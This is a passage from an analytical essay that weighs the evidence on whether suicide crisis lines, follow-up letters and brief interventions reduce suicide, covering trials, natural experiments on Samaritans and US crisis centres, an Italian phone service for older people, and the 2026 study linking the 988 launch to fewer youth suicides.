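The results on calls would be more informative than those on suicide attempts. If a fifth of the comparison group attempted suicide within a year, the session would have to cut attempts by more than half for a trial with about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is a lot to expect from one conversation, especially if it works only by persuading some patients to call.

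Researchers are nonetheless adapting the session for other patients. *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement with the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a version for people with schizophrenia and related disorders. It says crisis lines have been found to improve suicide outcomes. The original registry entry was more careful, stating that no data showed whether using the Veterans Crisis Line made a suicide attempt or death less likely.

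### Letters to people who had called

Follow-up letters have a longer history. In the 1970s the American psychiatrist Jerome Motto began sending short, friendly letters to former psychiatric patients who had dropped out of treatment. The letters asked for nothing in return. Motto and Bostrom published the trial's results in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001). Patients who received letters were less likely to die by suicide than those who did not, according to The Mental Elf's research commentary, *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*.

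In June 2020 the Veterans Crisis Line began sending similar letters to its callers. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024), in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, followed 102,709 veterans who contacted the line in the programme's first year. Each veteran was to receive nine cards over twelve months, in envelopes that also held the crisis line's number, so the letters were partly a repeated referral.

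The researchers randomised only who signed the letters, a clinician for half the veterans and a fellow veteran for the other half. The signature made no difference, with 7.6% of the first group and 7.4% of the second attempting suicide within a year. Everyone enrolled was to receive letters, according to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, so the randomised part can't show whether letters work better than no letters.

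The researchers compared 87,926 veterans who were sent letters with 139,576 similar callers who weren't, mainly because they had called before the programme began. Of those sent letters, 7.7% attempted suicide, compared with 7.8% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly attempts occurred, was 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09).

This result is observational, but readers could easily mistake it for a randomised one, because the paper's summary of it begins by describing a randomised trial of 102,709 veterans. The University of Washington's press release, *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis*, says that letters did not reduce attempts and calls this part of "the mixed results of the clinical trial".

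The distinction matters because everyone in the letters group called during the COVID-19 pandemic, while most of the comparison group called before it. If the pandemic made attempts more common among callers, it could have hidden a benefit of the letters. If it made hospitals less likely to see and record attempts, it could have hidden harm. The researchers rejected a difference-in-differences analysis because the groups' earlier trends were not parallel. They adjusted for the date of the call instead, which helps only as far as the model can separate the effects of the pandemic from those of a programme that began three months into it.

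The more encouraging finding, that letters led veterans to use more health care, has the same weakness, because it depends on statistical adjustment. After adjustment, veterans who received letters started outpatient mental health care at a 19% higher rate. Before adjustment, however, a smaller share of them received such care during the year (70.9% compared with 75.1%). The adjustment may well be right, since fewer of them had been in care beforehand.

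A later analysis covered 186,514 callers who had already been using veterans' health services. According to MDedge's *What Effect Can a 'Caring Message' Intervention Have?*, it again found no link between the letters and suicide attempts, other self-harm or deaths from all causes. It is not an independent test, because it concerns the same programme. Everyone compared in both analyses had called, so neither can show whether the call helped.

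### What brief treatment adds

Some brief support after a suicide attempt seems to reduce the risk of another. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials and found that the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the extra support than in the comparison groups (odds ratio 0.72, 0.54 to 0.95).

This is a substantial effect for a few hours of work, but it is uncertain. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. When the researchers used a method that estimates and adds apparently missing trials, the odds ratio rose to 0.84 and its interval (0.61 to 1.15) included 1, meaning no effect. They note that this method is unstable when trials differ as much as these do, and their other checks found no clear sign of missing studies. The paper also rates the strength of the evidence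 inconsistently, as moderate in the summary but no better than low in the results.

Much of this evidence concerns treatments that have little in common with a hotline. Of the 36 trials in the review, 17 tested brief psychotherapy, averaging five sessions of about 80 minutes each. Another 11 tested remote contact, such as phone calls, postcards and crisis cards. The review gives no separate pooled effect on suicide attempts for these 11 trials, but its table marks seven of them as ineffective.

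One of those seven is the 1993 green card trial. Another is a French trial of 987 patients. Its protocol, *ALGOS*, called for giving everyone in the programme who had survived a first attempt a card modelled on the one in the Evans trial, which the review does not include. For an earlier French trial, the review lists a phone call one month after discharge as effective and a call after three months as ineffective, so timing may matter.

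Even the more intensive treatments don't work reliably. The Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program combines about three therapy sessions with six later contacts. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* reports an 80% lower risk of repeat attempts in one trial, but Homan and colleagues list two later trials of the programme as ineffective. Pooling four trials, they estimate an odds ratio of 0.96, with an interval (0.28 to 3.32) that includes both a large benefit and serious harm.

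A typical hotline call lacks several features of these treatments. Therapists see the patient more than once and can learn what led to the attempt, and staff make contact on a schedule, so the patient doesn't have to ask for help at the worst moment. A hotline caller usually speaks once to a stranger, and only after deciding to call. Homan and colleagues argue that even a single session can reduce further attempts, which would make this difference matter less, but those sessions were planned treatment for people known to have attempted suicide.

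Hotline counsellors provide some of the same things, such as help with making a safety plan, and some offer to phone callers again later. Hotlines are also available in the middle of the night, when therapists usually aren't. That may be their greatest advantage, and trials of scheduled treatment can't measure it.

Some evidence suggests that follow-up contact prevents suicides. Roncete, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence*, reviewed 60 randomised trials of treatments that began within a month of self-harm. No type of treatment significantly reduced repeat self-harm. But in seven trials of brief support and continued contact, the odds of suicide after more than a year were about two-thirds lower than with usual care (odds ratio 0.34, 0.15 to 0.79).

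Much of the earlier case for this effect came from a World Health Organization trial of 1,867 patients in low- and middle-income countries. An hour-long session and up to nine later contacts were given to 922 patients, while 945 received usual care. The review of interventions for young people reports that this trial found fewer suicides but no overall effect on repeat attempts. Continued contact might make later attempts less dangerous, or make it more likely that someone finds the person in time. But chance could also explain much of the result, because deaths in such trials are so few. The median trial in Roncete and colleagues' review had 185 participants. At the rate Owens and colleagues found, about four deaths would be expected in a group that size over a year.

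Roncete and colleagues also estimated that the true odds ratio in a new setting would probably fall between 0.07 and 1.62, so they could not rule out that contact would make no difference elsewhere, or do harm. Usual care in the WHO trial countries may also have offered much less than patients receive in places with established crisis lines.

### No effect, or too few events?

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that a service has no effect or that the study could not detect one. The confidence intervals help to tell these apart. The table gives twelve-month results for the share of people who harmed themselves or attempted suicide at least once.

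| Study | What one group received | Outcome | With it | Without it | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotgrove and colleagues, 105 adolescents | Card for readmission | Repeat self-harm | 6.4% | 12.1% | 0.50 (0.12 to 2.04) |
| Evans and colleagues, 827 patients | Card for phone access | Repeat self-harm | 21.6% | 18.8% | 1.19 (0.85 to 1.67) |
| Buronfosse and colleagues, 182 patients followed up | Specialist hotline | Suicide attempt | 28.9% | 30.6% | 0.92 (0.49 to 1.74) |
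| Reger and colleagues, 227,502 cases, not randomised | Letters after a call | Suicide attempt | 7.7% | 7.8% | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09) |

The last ratio is an adjusted hazard ratio and the others are odds ratios. The odds ratio for the French hotline is calculated from the published percentages.

The adolescent trial and the French trial had too few events to show whether the service changed how many people harmed themselves or attempted suicide. Both intervals include a fall of about half in the odds and a rise of 70% or more.

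The Evans trial is more informative. Its confidence interval makes it unlikely that the card reduced the odds of repeat self-harm by more than about 15%. That is reasonable evidence against a large benefit from giving every patient a number to call, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Detecting a 10% relative reduction from a rate of 19% would take about 6,400 patients in each group, more than fifteen times as many as the trial had. For first-time patients alone, the interval included a fall of nearly half in the odds.

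The letters study recorded about 17,700 cases in which a caller attempted suicide, enough for a precise estimate. Its weakness is the comparison, which a larger sample would not fix. After adjustment, letters appeared to have almost no effect on attempts, but if the adjustment failed, that estimate is biased despite its narrow interval.

The Department of Veterans Affairs could have got a much better answer from the same programme by randomising those 102,709 callers to letters or no letters. A trial of that size could have detected a fall in attempts of about 6%. Earlier research suggested that letters might save lives, which was a reason to send them to everyone. The department could still have done so while randomising when each caller's letters began, as the ASIST trial did with counsellor training.

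## Suicide rates where crisis centres opened, 1950s to 2000s

The trials of phone access and follow-up were far too small to measure an effect on deaths. Towns, counties and states have many more people than those trials did, and crisis centres reached them at different times. Chad Varah founded the Samaritans in London in 1953, a suicide prevention centre opened in Los Angeles later that decade, and other communities copied both models over the next twenty years. Researchers treated this uneven spread as a natural experiment, in which events outside their control give a service to some places and not others.

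### The Samaritans dispute

In 1968 Bagley published a comparison of 15 British towns that had a Samaritans branch with matched towns that had none. According to Lester's *Effect of Suicide Prevention Centers on Suicide Rates in the United States* (1974), suicide rates had fallen in the towns with a branch and risen in the others.

In *Have the Samaritans lowered the suicide rate?*, Jennings, Barraclough and Moss (1978) chose control towns in four ways that they considered better than Bagley's. They found no significant difference between towns with and without a branch, and concluded that the scientific case for the Samaritans' effect on suicide was "seriously weakened". The same team had reported in 1977 that suicide rates fell to the same extent in boroughs with and without a branch.

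The estimated effect of a branch depends heavily on the control town, which is used to estimate what the suicide rate would have been without the branch. Suppose the rate in a town with a branch falls from 14 to 12 per 100,000. If the control town's rate rises from 12 to 13, the branch seems to have lowered suicide by three per 100,000. If the control town's rate also falls from 14 to 12, the branch seems to have had no effect. Two towns with these different trends could both match the first in size and region, and nobody can check directly which one shows what would have happened there without a branch.

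In a town of 100,000 people that averages 12 suicides a year, chance alone could produce 8 one year and 16 the next. If people tend to open a crisis centre after a few bad years, regression to the mean will make the centre look more effective than it is, because a control town that had no bad years won't show the same fall.

Bagley's analysis also contained statistical errors, according to Lester's review of the evidence on prevention centres, *L'efficacité des centres de prévention du suicide* (1994). Once Lester corrected them, the figures no longer supported Bagley's conclusion.

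Britain's suicide rate fell in the 1960s, as Samaritans branches multiplied and household gas became much less poisonous. Supporters of the Samaritans also pointed to this fall as evidence for the service. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides involving gas fell in every age and sex group as the supply changed, while other suicides generally rose, markedly in some groups. A listening service ought to reduce suicides of every kind, so the change in the gas explains this pattern far better than the growth of the Samaritans does.

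Unemployment data also suggest that the change in Britain's gas supply hid a worsening trend in suicide. Unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, and in Britain that had usually gone with more suicide. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, excluded deaths involving gas and found that the remaining suicides followed unemployment closely from 1955 to 1980. This evidence is not conclusive, because two series that both drift upwards will often look related.

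The gas supply is a confounder because it changed alongside the service and also affected suicide rates. It is a bigger problem for the national trend than for comparisons between towns, because its effect would cancel out if the gas changed at about the same time in towns with and without a branch. In the 1994 review, Lester cites later analyses of British data in which the spread of branches was associated with lower suicide rates even after adjusting for the gas supply. But Britain had only one gas changeover and one spread of the Samaritans, and they overlapped, so a statistical model has little data to separate their effects.

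### American cities and counties

More than 200 centres had opened in the United States by the early 1970s. In the 1974 study, Lester first compared suicide rates in 1960 and 1968. The average rate fell from 12.5 to 12.1 per 100,000 in 17 cities with a centre and rose from 9.2 to 9.5 in 25 cities without one. Neither change was statistically significant. The cities with centres were also much larger and started with higher rates.

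Lester then used figures for 1969 and selected three groups of eight cities with similar populations. The averages below come from the rates the paper lists for each city.

| Eight cities in each group | Suicides per 100,000 in 1960 | In 1969 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No centre | 9.4 | 10.7 | +1.3 |
| Centre by 1967 | 11.3 | 12.3 | +1.0 |
| Centre by 1969 but not by 1967 | 10.7 | 11.6 | +0.9 |

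Suicide rose a little less in the cities with centres, but the differences were well within what chance could produce. Among the cities that had a centre by 1967, Milwaukee's rate rose from 10.1 to 15.3 suicides per 100,000, while Tampa's fell from 17.3 to 15.7. Compared with the change in cities without early centres, the change in the eight cities with them could have been anywhere from 2.4 suicides per 100,000 lower to 1.7 higher (an approximate 95% interval). The study therefore couldn't rule out a fall of a fifth in the suicide rate, which would be a major success.

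Lester also noted that American cities often opened a centre because their suicide rate was high, so the rate might have risen faster without one. A 1977 study by Bridge and colleagues found no difference in suicide rates between North Carolina counties with and without a centre.

The most careful of the early American studies was *An analysis of the effects of suicide prevention facilities on suicide rates* (Miller, Coombs and colleagues, 1984). It compared the change in suicide rates in counties that added centres between 1968 and 1973 with the change in counties that did not, a simple form of difference-in-differences. The researchers found a reduction only among young white women, and found it again in a different set of counties over a different period.

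In a 1997 review, Lester converted the Miller result into a correlation of −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that more centres always went with proportionally less suicide, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. At −0.05, centres account for about 0.25% of the variation in suicide rates. The correlation is too weak to be statistically significant, even with more than 900 observations. If it averages over everyone, however, the effect among young white women could be larger.

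A finding in a single subgroup is usually suspect. If researchers test twelve groups for an effect that doesn't exist, and the tests are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant fall. The second set of counties makes luck a much less likely explanation, because after a fluke the same group would show a significant fall again only about one time in 40. The finding is also more plausible because young white women were the centres' most frequent callers, and a service should have its clearest effect on the people who use it.

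Repeating the study does less to rule out confounding. Counties in either set that opened a crisis centre may also have been expanding clinics or student services that helped young women. Hamilton and Klimes-Dougan (2015), in *Gender Differences in Suicide Prevention Responses*, report that Miller and colleagues looked at the number of mental health facilities, which partly addresses this concern.

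A study by Medoff, also from 1984, compared US states using data for 1979. As Hamilton and Klimes-Dougan describe it, each additional centre was associated with 3.7 fewer suicides per 100,000 white men aged 15 to 64 and one fewer per 100,000 white women. Medoff estimated that the centres saved 2,821 men and 789 women that year. Men have a higher suicide rate, so the same proportional effect would save more of them. But if Medoff was right, it is odd that Miller and colleagues found no reduction among men.

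Medoff's estimate is also hard to believe if it means 3.7 fewer suicides per 100,000 for each new centre. With 200 centres, the average state would have had four, which would have lowered the suicide rate among white men of working age by about 15 per 100,000. Lester describes Medoff's measure as the density of centres, so the unit may not be a single centre. In any case, a comparison of states in one year can't show whether the centres came before the lower rates.

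Young women die by suicide much less often than men, so even if the Miller finding is correct, a large percentage fall among them would barely change a county's overall suicide rate. Miller and colleagues note that the national rate rose slightly while centres spread to nearly every metropolitan area.

### Averaging the studies

Lester's 1997 review covered fourteen studies of whether places with crisis centres had less suicide, according to the *Summary of research and evaluation of crisis helplines* (2013), published by the Australian crisis line Lifeline. The average correlation between centres and suicide was −0.16, and adding three later studies weakened it to −0.09. If both figures are simple averages, those three must have averaged about +0.24, meaning that suicide was more common where there were more centres.

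A correlation of −0.16 means that a place whose provision of centres is one standard deviation above average tends to have a suicide rate 0.16 standard deviations below average. In the 24 cities of Lester's 1974 study, the 1969 suicide rates averaged 11.6 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. With that much variation, a correlation of −0.16 corresponds to about 0.5 fewer suicides per 100,000, or 4% of the average rate, and −0.09 to about 0.3 fewer, or 2%.

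Those would be worthwhile reductions, and about as large as anyone should expect from a service that few people use. But they are also small enough for a modest bias to produce them. The average correlation has three parts:

$$\bar{r} = \rho + \bar{b} + \bar{e}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation that the centres' real effect would produce, $\bar{b}$ is the average bias from differences between places with and without centres, and $\bar{e}$ is the average chance error. Adding studies shrinks $\bar{e}$ towards zero but doesn't reduce $\bar{b}$ unless the new studies are biased in the opposite direction.

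The bias could run in either direction. If cities open centres because many people are dying by suicide, comparing cities in a single year will make centres look harmful. Comparing rates before and after the opening may make them look helpful, because unusually high rates tend to fall on their own (regression to the mean). Prosperous places with strong charities might also have more centres and lower suicide rates for reasons unrelated to the phone line.

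Such comparisons can be misleading. The Japanese study *Analysing the Impacts of Financial Support for Regional Suicide Prevention Programmes* (2021) found that spending on telephone support was associated with more suicides among women for family- and school-related reasons, and concluded that the phone programmes "probably increased" these suicides. A simpler explanation is that local governments spent more on phone lines where more women were in trouble. Correlations that favour crisis centres call for the same caution.

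Some of the studies were also very small. An analysis of Canada by Leenaars and Lester found that provinces with more centres had less suicide in 1985, but the relationship was not statistically significant. *The Impact of Suicide Prevention Centers on the Suicide Rate in the Canadian Provinces* repeated the analysis for 1994 to 1998 and again found a weak relationship in the same direction. Canada has only ten provinces, and with ten observations a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 to be significant, which a realistic effect would almost never produce.

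The studies are also not independent of one another. Medoff and Lester both analysed American states in overlapping periods, so anything peculiar to those states could affect both results. Lester also carried out several of the studies in the review, presumably with similar methods.

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from this evidence. Dew and colleagues combined the available studies in 1987 and found no overall effect of centres on suicide rates. Lester suggested in 1974 that the centres might not prevent suicide, but by 1994 he thought newer studies gave some reason for optimism. Lifeline reports that the Australian psychiatrist Robert Goldney found the 1997 review "unusually persuasive" given the difficulty of the research.

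The reviews by Dew and Lester conflict less than they seem to. A true effect of 2% to 4% would be very hard to detect in the studies that Dew and colleagues had. Slightly biased comparisons could plausibly produce an average of −0.09 even if the centres had no effect. The studies make it unlikely that opening a centre cut local suicide rates dramatically, but we can't tell from them whether there was a small benefit or none.

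### A phone service for older people in Italy

A study from northern Italy followed the people who used one service, TeleHelp-TeleCheck, instead of comparing places. The service began in the Veneto region in 1988. Each client received an alarm device to summon help, and trained, paid staff phoned twice a week to chat and ask what the person needed. Clients could also call at any hour.

De Leo, Dello Buono and Dwyer (2002), in *Suicide among the elderly*, studied 18,641 clients aged 65 or over between 1988 and 1998. The clients were 80 years old on average, 84% were women and 73% lived alone. The researchers expected 20.86 suicides, based on the region's suicide rates for people of the same sex and marital status. They found six, or 29% of the expected number (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 62.5%).

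The expected number of suicides is uncertain because much of it comes from divorced clients. They accounted for under 2% of the total time people spent in the service but 5.96 of the expected suicides. The researchers applied a yearly rate of about 424 per 100,000 to divorced women, compared with 13 for widows. A rate that high may come from a few deaths in a tiny population, or from an error. Leaving out divorced clients, none of whom died by suicide, reduces the expected number to 14.9. The six suicides that occurred are 40% of that number, and chance alone would still produce six or fewer less than 1% of the time.

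The researchers present the study as confirming an earlier result, but the study includes the earlier data. *Lower Suicide Rates Associated With a Tele-Help/Tele-Check Service for the Elderly* (De Leo and Carollo, 1995) had reported one suicide in the first four years, against 7.44 expected. Subtracting those figures leaves about five suicides in the next seven years, against 13.4 expected, which is still well below the expected number but a smaller proportional difference than in the first four years.

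The benefit seemed to be greater for women, with two suicides against 11.98 expected. Among men there were four against 8.88 expected, too few deaths to establish the "apparent lack of benefit" that De Leo and colleagues describe. The confidence interval for men runs from about 12% to 115% of the expected number, so the service could have prevented most male suicides or none.

It is harder to know whether these clients would have had an ordinary suicide rate without the service. De Leo and colleagues argue that it would have been higher. Doctors and social workers referred clients because of disability, isolation or mental illness, and 22% of clients had depression, compared with 2% of the researchers' comparison population. The clients were also old even for people over 65, and the calculation of expected suicides did not adjust for age within that group. If these were the only differences,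 the study would understate the benefit.

However, every client had accepted the service after a doctor or social worker noticed a problem and arranged help. Older people who refuse help, or whose despair nobody notices, appear only in the general population, and they may be at greater risk than people with a diagnosis and an attentive doctor. Some clients also left the service when they entered an institution, so the count could have missed later suicides, although the researchers did include one person who died after leaving.

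The Hong Kong helpline study found the opposite, but its callers had sought help in a crisis, while the Italian clients mostly joined through a referral, often for physical or social needs. How people enter a service can skew such comparisons in either direction, so the suicide rate among users can't by itself prove that a service helps or harms them.

The Italian service was also more like the scheduled contact in the follow-up trials than like a crisis line, so even if it prevented suicides, that would be little evidence of the effect of a single call.

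People waiting to join the service would have made a better comparison group, because someone had referred them too. A 1992 study by De Leo and colleagues compared 299 users with 275 people on the waiting list or who had just joined. Those who had used the service for at least six months had lower depression scores, fewer hospital admissions and fewer requests for home visits by a doctor. But at the suicide rate the researchers expected for their clients, a group of 275 would have less than one suicide in ten years.

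## Youth suicides after the launch of 988

Studies of the early crisis centres compared places that had one with places that didn't. That wasn't possible with 988, because the number went live across the whole United States on 16 July 2022. Patel, Liu and Jena instead compared suicides after the launch with earlier trends. In a research letter published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, they estimate that 4,372 (11%) fewer people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide in the two and a half years after the launch than expected from those trends. Suicides in this age group did fall, but it is much less clear how much of the fall was due to 988.

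### What changed in July 2022

People who dialled 988 after the launch reached the same network of centres as before, according to *A Qualitative Investigation of Preparedness for the Launch of 988*. But the new number was much easier to remember, and about $1.5 billion in federal money went into expanding the centres and their staff. The launch also brought publicity. Vibrant, the network's administrator, had expected calls to rise by as much as 50% within a year. Calls, texts and chats together rose by 45% in the launch week alone.

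Use kept growing after that. Purtle and colleagues counted 16.3 million contacts between July 2022 and December 2024: 11.5 million calls, 2.9 million texts and 1.9 million chats. About 1.8 million of these went on to the Veterans Crisis Line. KFF's total of 23.3 million contacts by March 2026 excludes such calls, and including them brings it to about 26 million. Also excluding them, 988's predecessor received 277,407 contacts in June 2022, and 988 has often received around 700,000 a month since late 2025. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* reports that contacts grew by 23% in the 2025 fiscal year.

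These figures overstate how many more people got help. Some people contact 988 more than once, and others would have called a different line before 988 launched. KFF notes that only about 200 of the country's 573 hotline centres belonged to the 988 network in 2024.

### Projected and actual deaths

Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* reports that the researchers started with death certificates from January 1999 to June 2022. They fitted a seasonal ARIMA model, which predicts each period's deaths from the periods just before it and from the same season in earlier years. They then used the model to project deaths over the next ten quarters, through December 2024, assuming earlier patterns continued.

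The model predicted 39,901 suicides at ages 15 to 34, with a 95% confidence interval of 38,924 to 40,878, but the actual number was 35,529, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). This is so far below the interval that random variation around the old trend is very unlikely to explain the difference. However, the interval doesn't account for the main uncertainty, which is whether the trend would have changed without 988.

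Some reports got the age range wrong. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, an Associated Press story (Shastri, 2026), gives it as 15 to 23. Lines for Life, an Oregon organisation that runs a youth crisis line, said the reductions were "sharpest" at those ages.

Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* reports that the researchers first looked at all ages together, where the apparent effect was slight, and found the large shortfall among young people when they broke the figures down by age. They had a good reason to look at young people, who use 988 more than others do. Still, the model may have predicted too many deaths at some ages and too few at others, so choosing the group with the largest shortfall makes it more likely that the model's error is part of the result.

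### Would the old trend have continued?

The suicide rate at these ages was about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 and had risen substantially by the launch. The model predicted an average of about 15,960 suicides a year after the launch, which is above the 2021 count of 15,390 reported in *Provisional Estimates of Suicide by Demographic Characteristics* (Curtin, Garnett and Ahmad, 2023). The actual average was about 14,210. So roughly a third of the 4,372 "fewer deaths" come from a predicted rise that didn't happen, and the rest come from a fall below the 2021 level.

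The estimated effect is smaller under the simpler assumption that deaths would have stayed at their 2021 level. About 38,500 people would then have died over the same period, and actual deaths were 7.7% lower. Using the 2022 level, the difference is 3.3%, but 988 was already running for part of that year, so this comparison could hide some of its benefit. Neither assumption is necessarily better than the model.

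The national suicide rate for all ages had also stopped climbing after 2018 and dipped to 13.5 per 100,000 in 2020, according to *Notes from the Field*, a CDC report. This is a reason to doubt a forecast based on decades of increases, though it doesn't prove that the rate among young people had stopped rising.

The timing of the fall also makes it harder to credit 988, because the rate fell no faster once the line was running all year. The suicide rate at ages 15 to 34 was about 17.4 per 100,000 in 2021 and 16.6 in 2022, calculated from Curtin and colleagues' figures. AFSP puts it at 15.9 in 2023 and 15.2 in 2024. The rate therefore fell by about 0.8 in 2022, when 988 was running for less than half the year, and by about 0.7 in each of the next two years.

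988 could explain the whole fall in 2022 only if suicides dropped about 9% below their 2021 level as soon as the number went live. Yearly figures can't rule that out, but the decline more likely began before the launch. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* describes 2021, at the height of the pandemic, as the peak for people aged 10 to 24.

Among adults 35 and older, by contrast, the suicide rate rose in every age group between 2021 and 2022. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* reports that total suicide deaths across all ages peaked in 2022 and were only about 600 lower in 2024. They then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, according to provisional figures in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), while contacts with 988 kept growing. These totals are consistent with a benefit for young people, but anyone who credits 988 with a large benefit has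 to explain why so little of it appeared among middle-aged adults.

### Older people, cancer and England

The researchers ran several checks to see whether something other than 988 could explain the shortfall.

| Group | Rise in answered calls | Deaths compared with projection (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides at ages 15 to 34, whole country | | 11.0% lower (8.7% to 13.1%) |
| Same ages, ten states with the largest rise in calls | 146.2% | 18.2% lower (15.2% to 21.1%) |
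| Same ages, ten states with the smallest rise | 23.6% | 10.6% lower (7.9% to 13.2%) |
| Suicides at 65 and over | | 4.5% lower (1.8% to 7.1%) |
| Cancer deaths | | No significant change |
| Suicides among young people in England | | No similar reduction |

If 988 works, the shortfall should be smaller among people over 65, who are less likely to use it. But if 988 did little for them, their 4.5% shortfall must have another cause. The model may have predicted too many deaths, or other changes may have reduced suicide. Either could also explain part of the 11.0% shortfall among young people. Subtracting 4.5 from 11.0 leaves 6.5 percentage points, which is a crude correction but a reason not to credit 988 with all 11.

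Deaths can also be lower than projected without having declined. The Harvard Gazette reports that suicide mortality among people over 65 fell by 4.5%, but that figure compares actual deaths with the projection. Curtin and colleagues counted 9,652 suicides in this group in 2021 and 10,381 in 2022.

The cancer check guards against errors in the data. If death certificates had gone missing, or the population figures were wrong, cancer deaths should have appeared to fall too. The check does much less to rule out social explanations, because loneliness and unemployment don't change cancer deaths among young people within months. Drug overdoses would have been a stricter test, since they share some of suicide's causes.

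England offers better evidence against one rival explanation. If young people everywhere had recovered as the pandemic ended, suicides there should have fallen too. England is a useful comparison because its national crisis line did not change in 2022. Shastri writes that England had no comparable lifeline, but the Samaritans had been answering calls there for decades. However, England is only one country, with about a sixth of the US population, and the pandemic affected its schools and economy differently.

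The researchers also refitted the model without the pandemic years, and deaths were still below the projection. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Patel says this suggests that suicides were not just returning to their pre-pandemic level. Leaving out those years does answer the concern that high suicide numbers in 2021 raised the forecast, but it also means projecting the steep rise of the 2010s over an even longer period. If the old trend was still rising in 2019, suicides could have returned to their 2019 level and still been well below that forecast.

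### The states where calls grew most

The comparison between states is the most persuasive check, because it connects the shortfall to use of the line. Scientific American lists the ten states with the largest relative growth in calls as North Dakota, Virginia, Indiana, New York, Rhode Island, Missouri, Maryland, Vermont, Connecticut and West Virginia. Their combined answered calls rose from 32,635 a month to 80,338. The ten with the smallest growth were Tennessee, Alabama, Texas, South Carolina, New Mexico, Mississippi, Illinois, Delaware, Wisconsin and Maine, where combined answered calls rose from 39,835 a month to 49,226.

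AJMC describes the result as a potential dose-response relationship, in which more treatment goes with a larger effect. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) relies on the same pattern when it argues that the question is no longer whether 988 works. It also describes the first group as the states with the highest use, but the researchers ranked states by growth in use. Alaska, which had the highest contact rate in 2024 according to Purtle and colleagues, isn't in the group.

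The shortfall in the low-growth states is harder to explain. Their calls rose by less than a quarter, yet suicides were still 10.6% below projection. A straight line through the two groups gives a rough idea of how much the growth in calls could explain:

$$\text{shortfall} \approx 9.1 + 0.062 \times \text{growth in calls}$$

The slope is the difference in shortfall between the groups (7.6 percentage points) divided by the difference in call growth (122.6 percentage points). With no growth in calls, the line still gives a shortfall of about 9%. By this estimate, growth in calls accounts for only about 2 points of the 11-point national shortfall, or some 700 of the 4,372 deaths.

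A line drawn through only two points is weak evidence. The published intervals alone allow a shortfall at zero growth of anywhere from about 6% to 12%. The measure of use is also poor, because it counts callers of all ages and leaves out texts and chats, which young people may prefer. Routing by phone number also placed some callers in the wrong state until late 2024. These errors could make the line flatter than the real relationship.

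However, the link between growth in calls and the shortfall in suicides may depend entirely on the ten high-growth states. Those states have about a sixth of the US population and a shortfall much larger than the national 11.0%. The shortfall in the low-growth states was 10.6%, so the shortfall in the thirty states in between must have been below the national figure. If young people's suicides were spread roughly in proportion to population, it was around 9%. Calls grew more in these thirty states than in the low-growth states, but suicides were apparently no further below projection. This estimate is only approximate, because separate projections for groups of states need not add up to the national one.

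Those states differ from the others in many ways. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that differences in uptake "are unlikely to be random", since states with high uptake may also have invested more in suicide prevention generally. By 2024 all ten high-growth states had expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, while six of the ten low-growth states had not. The study's researchers warn that suicide trends already differed between states before the launch.

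The latest state figures fit either explanation. AFSP reports that the suicide rate for all ages fell most between 2023 and 2024 in Vermont (19%) and West Virginia (11%), both high-growth states. But Vermont is small, so its decline represents only about 22 deaths.

### How much could the extra contacts have done?

A rough calculation from the number of users also suggests that the extra contacts can't explain most of the shortfall. If contacts had stayed at their June 2022 level, the line would have received about 8.3 million by the end of 2024, not counting veterans' calls. It received about 14.5 million, or 6.2 million more. Purtle and colleagues assume that people who used 988 in this period contacted it twice on average, which would mean about 3.1 million extra users.

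The line's data don't include users' ages. If half of the extra users were 15 to 34 and their yearly risk of suicide was 0.3%, the rate among callers to the Veterans Crisis Line described earlier, about 4,600 of them would die by suicide within a year. To account for all 4,372 fewer deaths, 988 would have to prevent nearly all of these deaths. If every extra user was in this age group, it would still have to prevent almost half of the group's expected deaths.

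The assumptions are rough, and some of these people were at risk for longer than a year. But the veterans' rate is probably too high for 988's users, and the calculation counts everyone who switched from another hotline as newly helped. If contact instead cut the risk by 10%, it would have prevented about 460 deaths, or just over 1% of the number projected.

The launch could have helped in ways that don't depend on the number of contacts. With more staff, centres could answer faster and give better help to people who would have called the old number anyway. Publicity might have made it easier to talk about suicide or ask a friend for help, and some people may have got through a bad night because they knew they could call. These benefits could reach even states where calls hardly grew. But they would have to be large to explain a 9% shortfall, and nobody has measured them.

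Awareness of 988 may also be too low for such a large effect. In a study published in March 2026, Ueda-Ballmer asked adults under 50 where they look for mental health support. Most did not name 988, and far more named generative AI than 988.

### What else changed

The end of the pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation. *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Miami Herald, quotes the social work professor Jonathan Singer, who recalls "a sense of optimism and hope" in 2022. Suicide prevention programmes were also spreading through schools, faith communities and social media at about that time. Singer finds the decline in youth suicides encouraging but says there is no good explanation for it.

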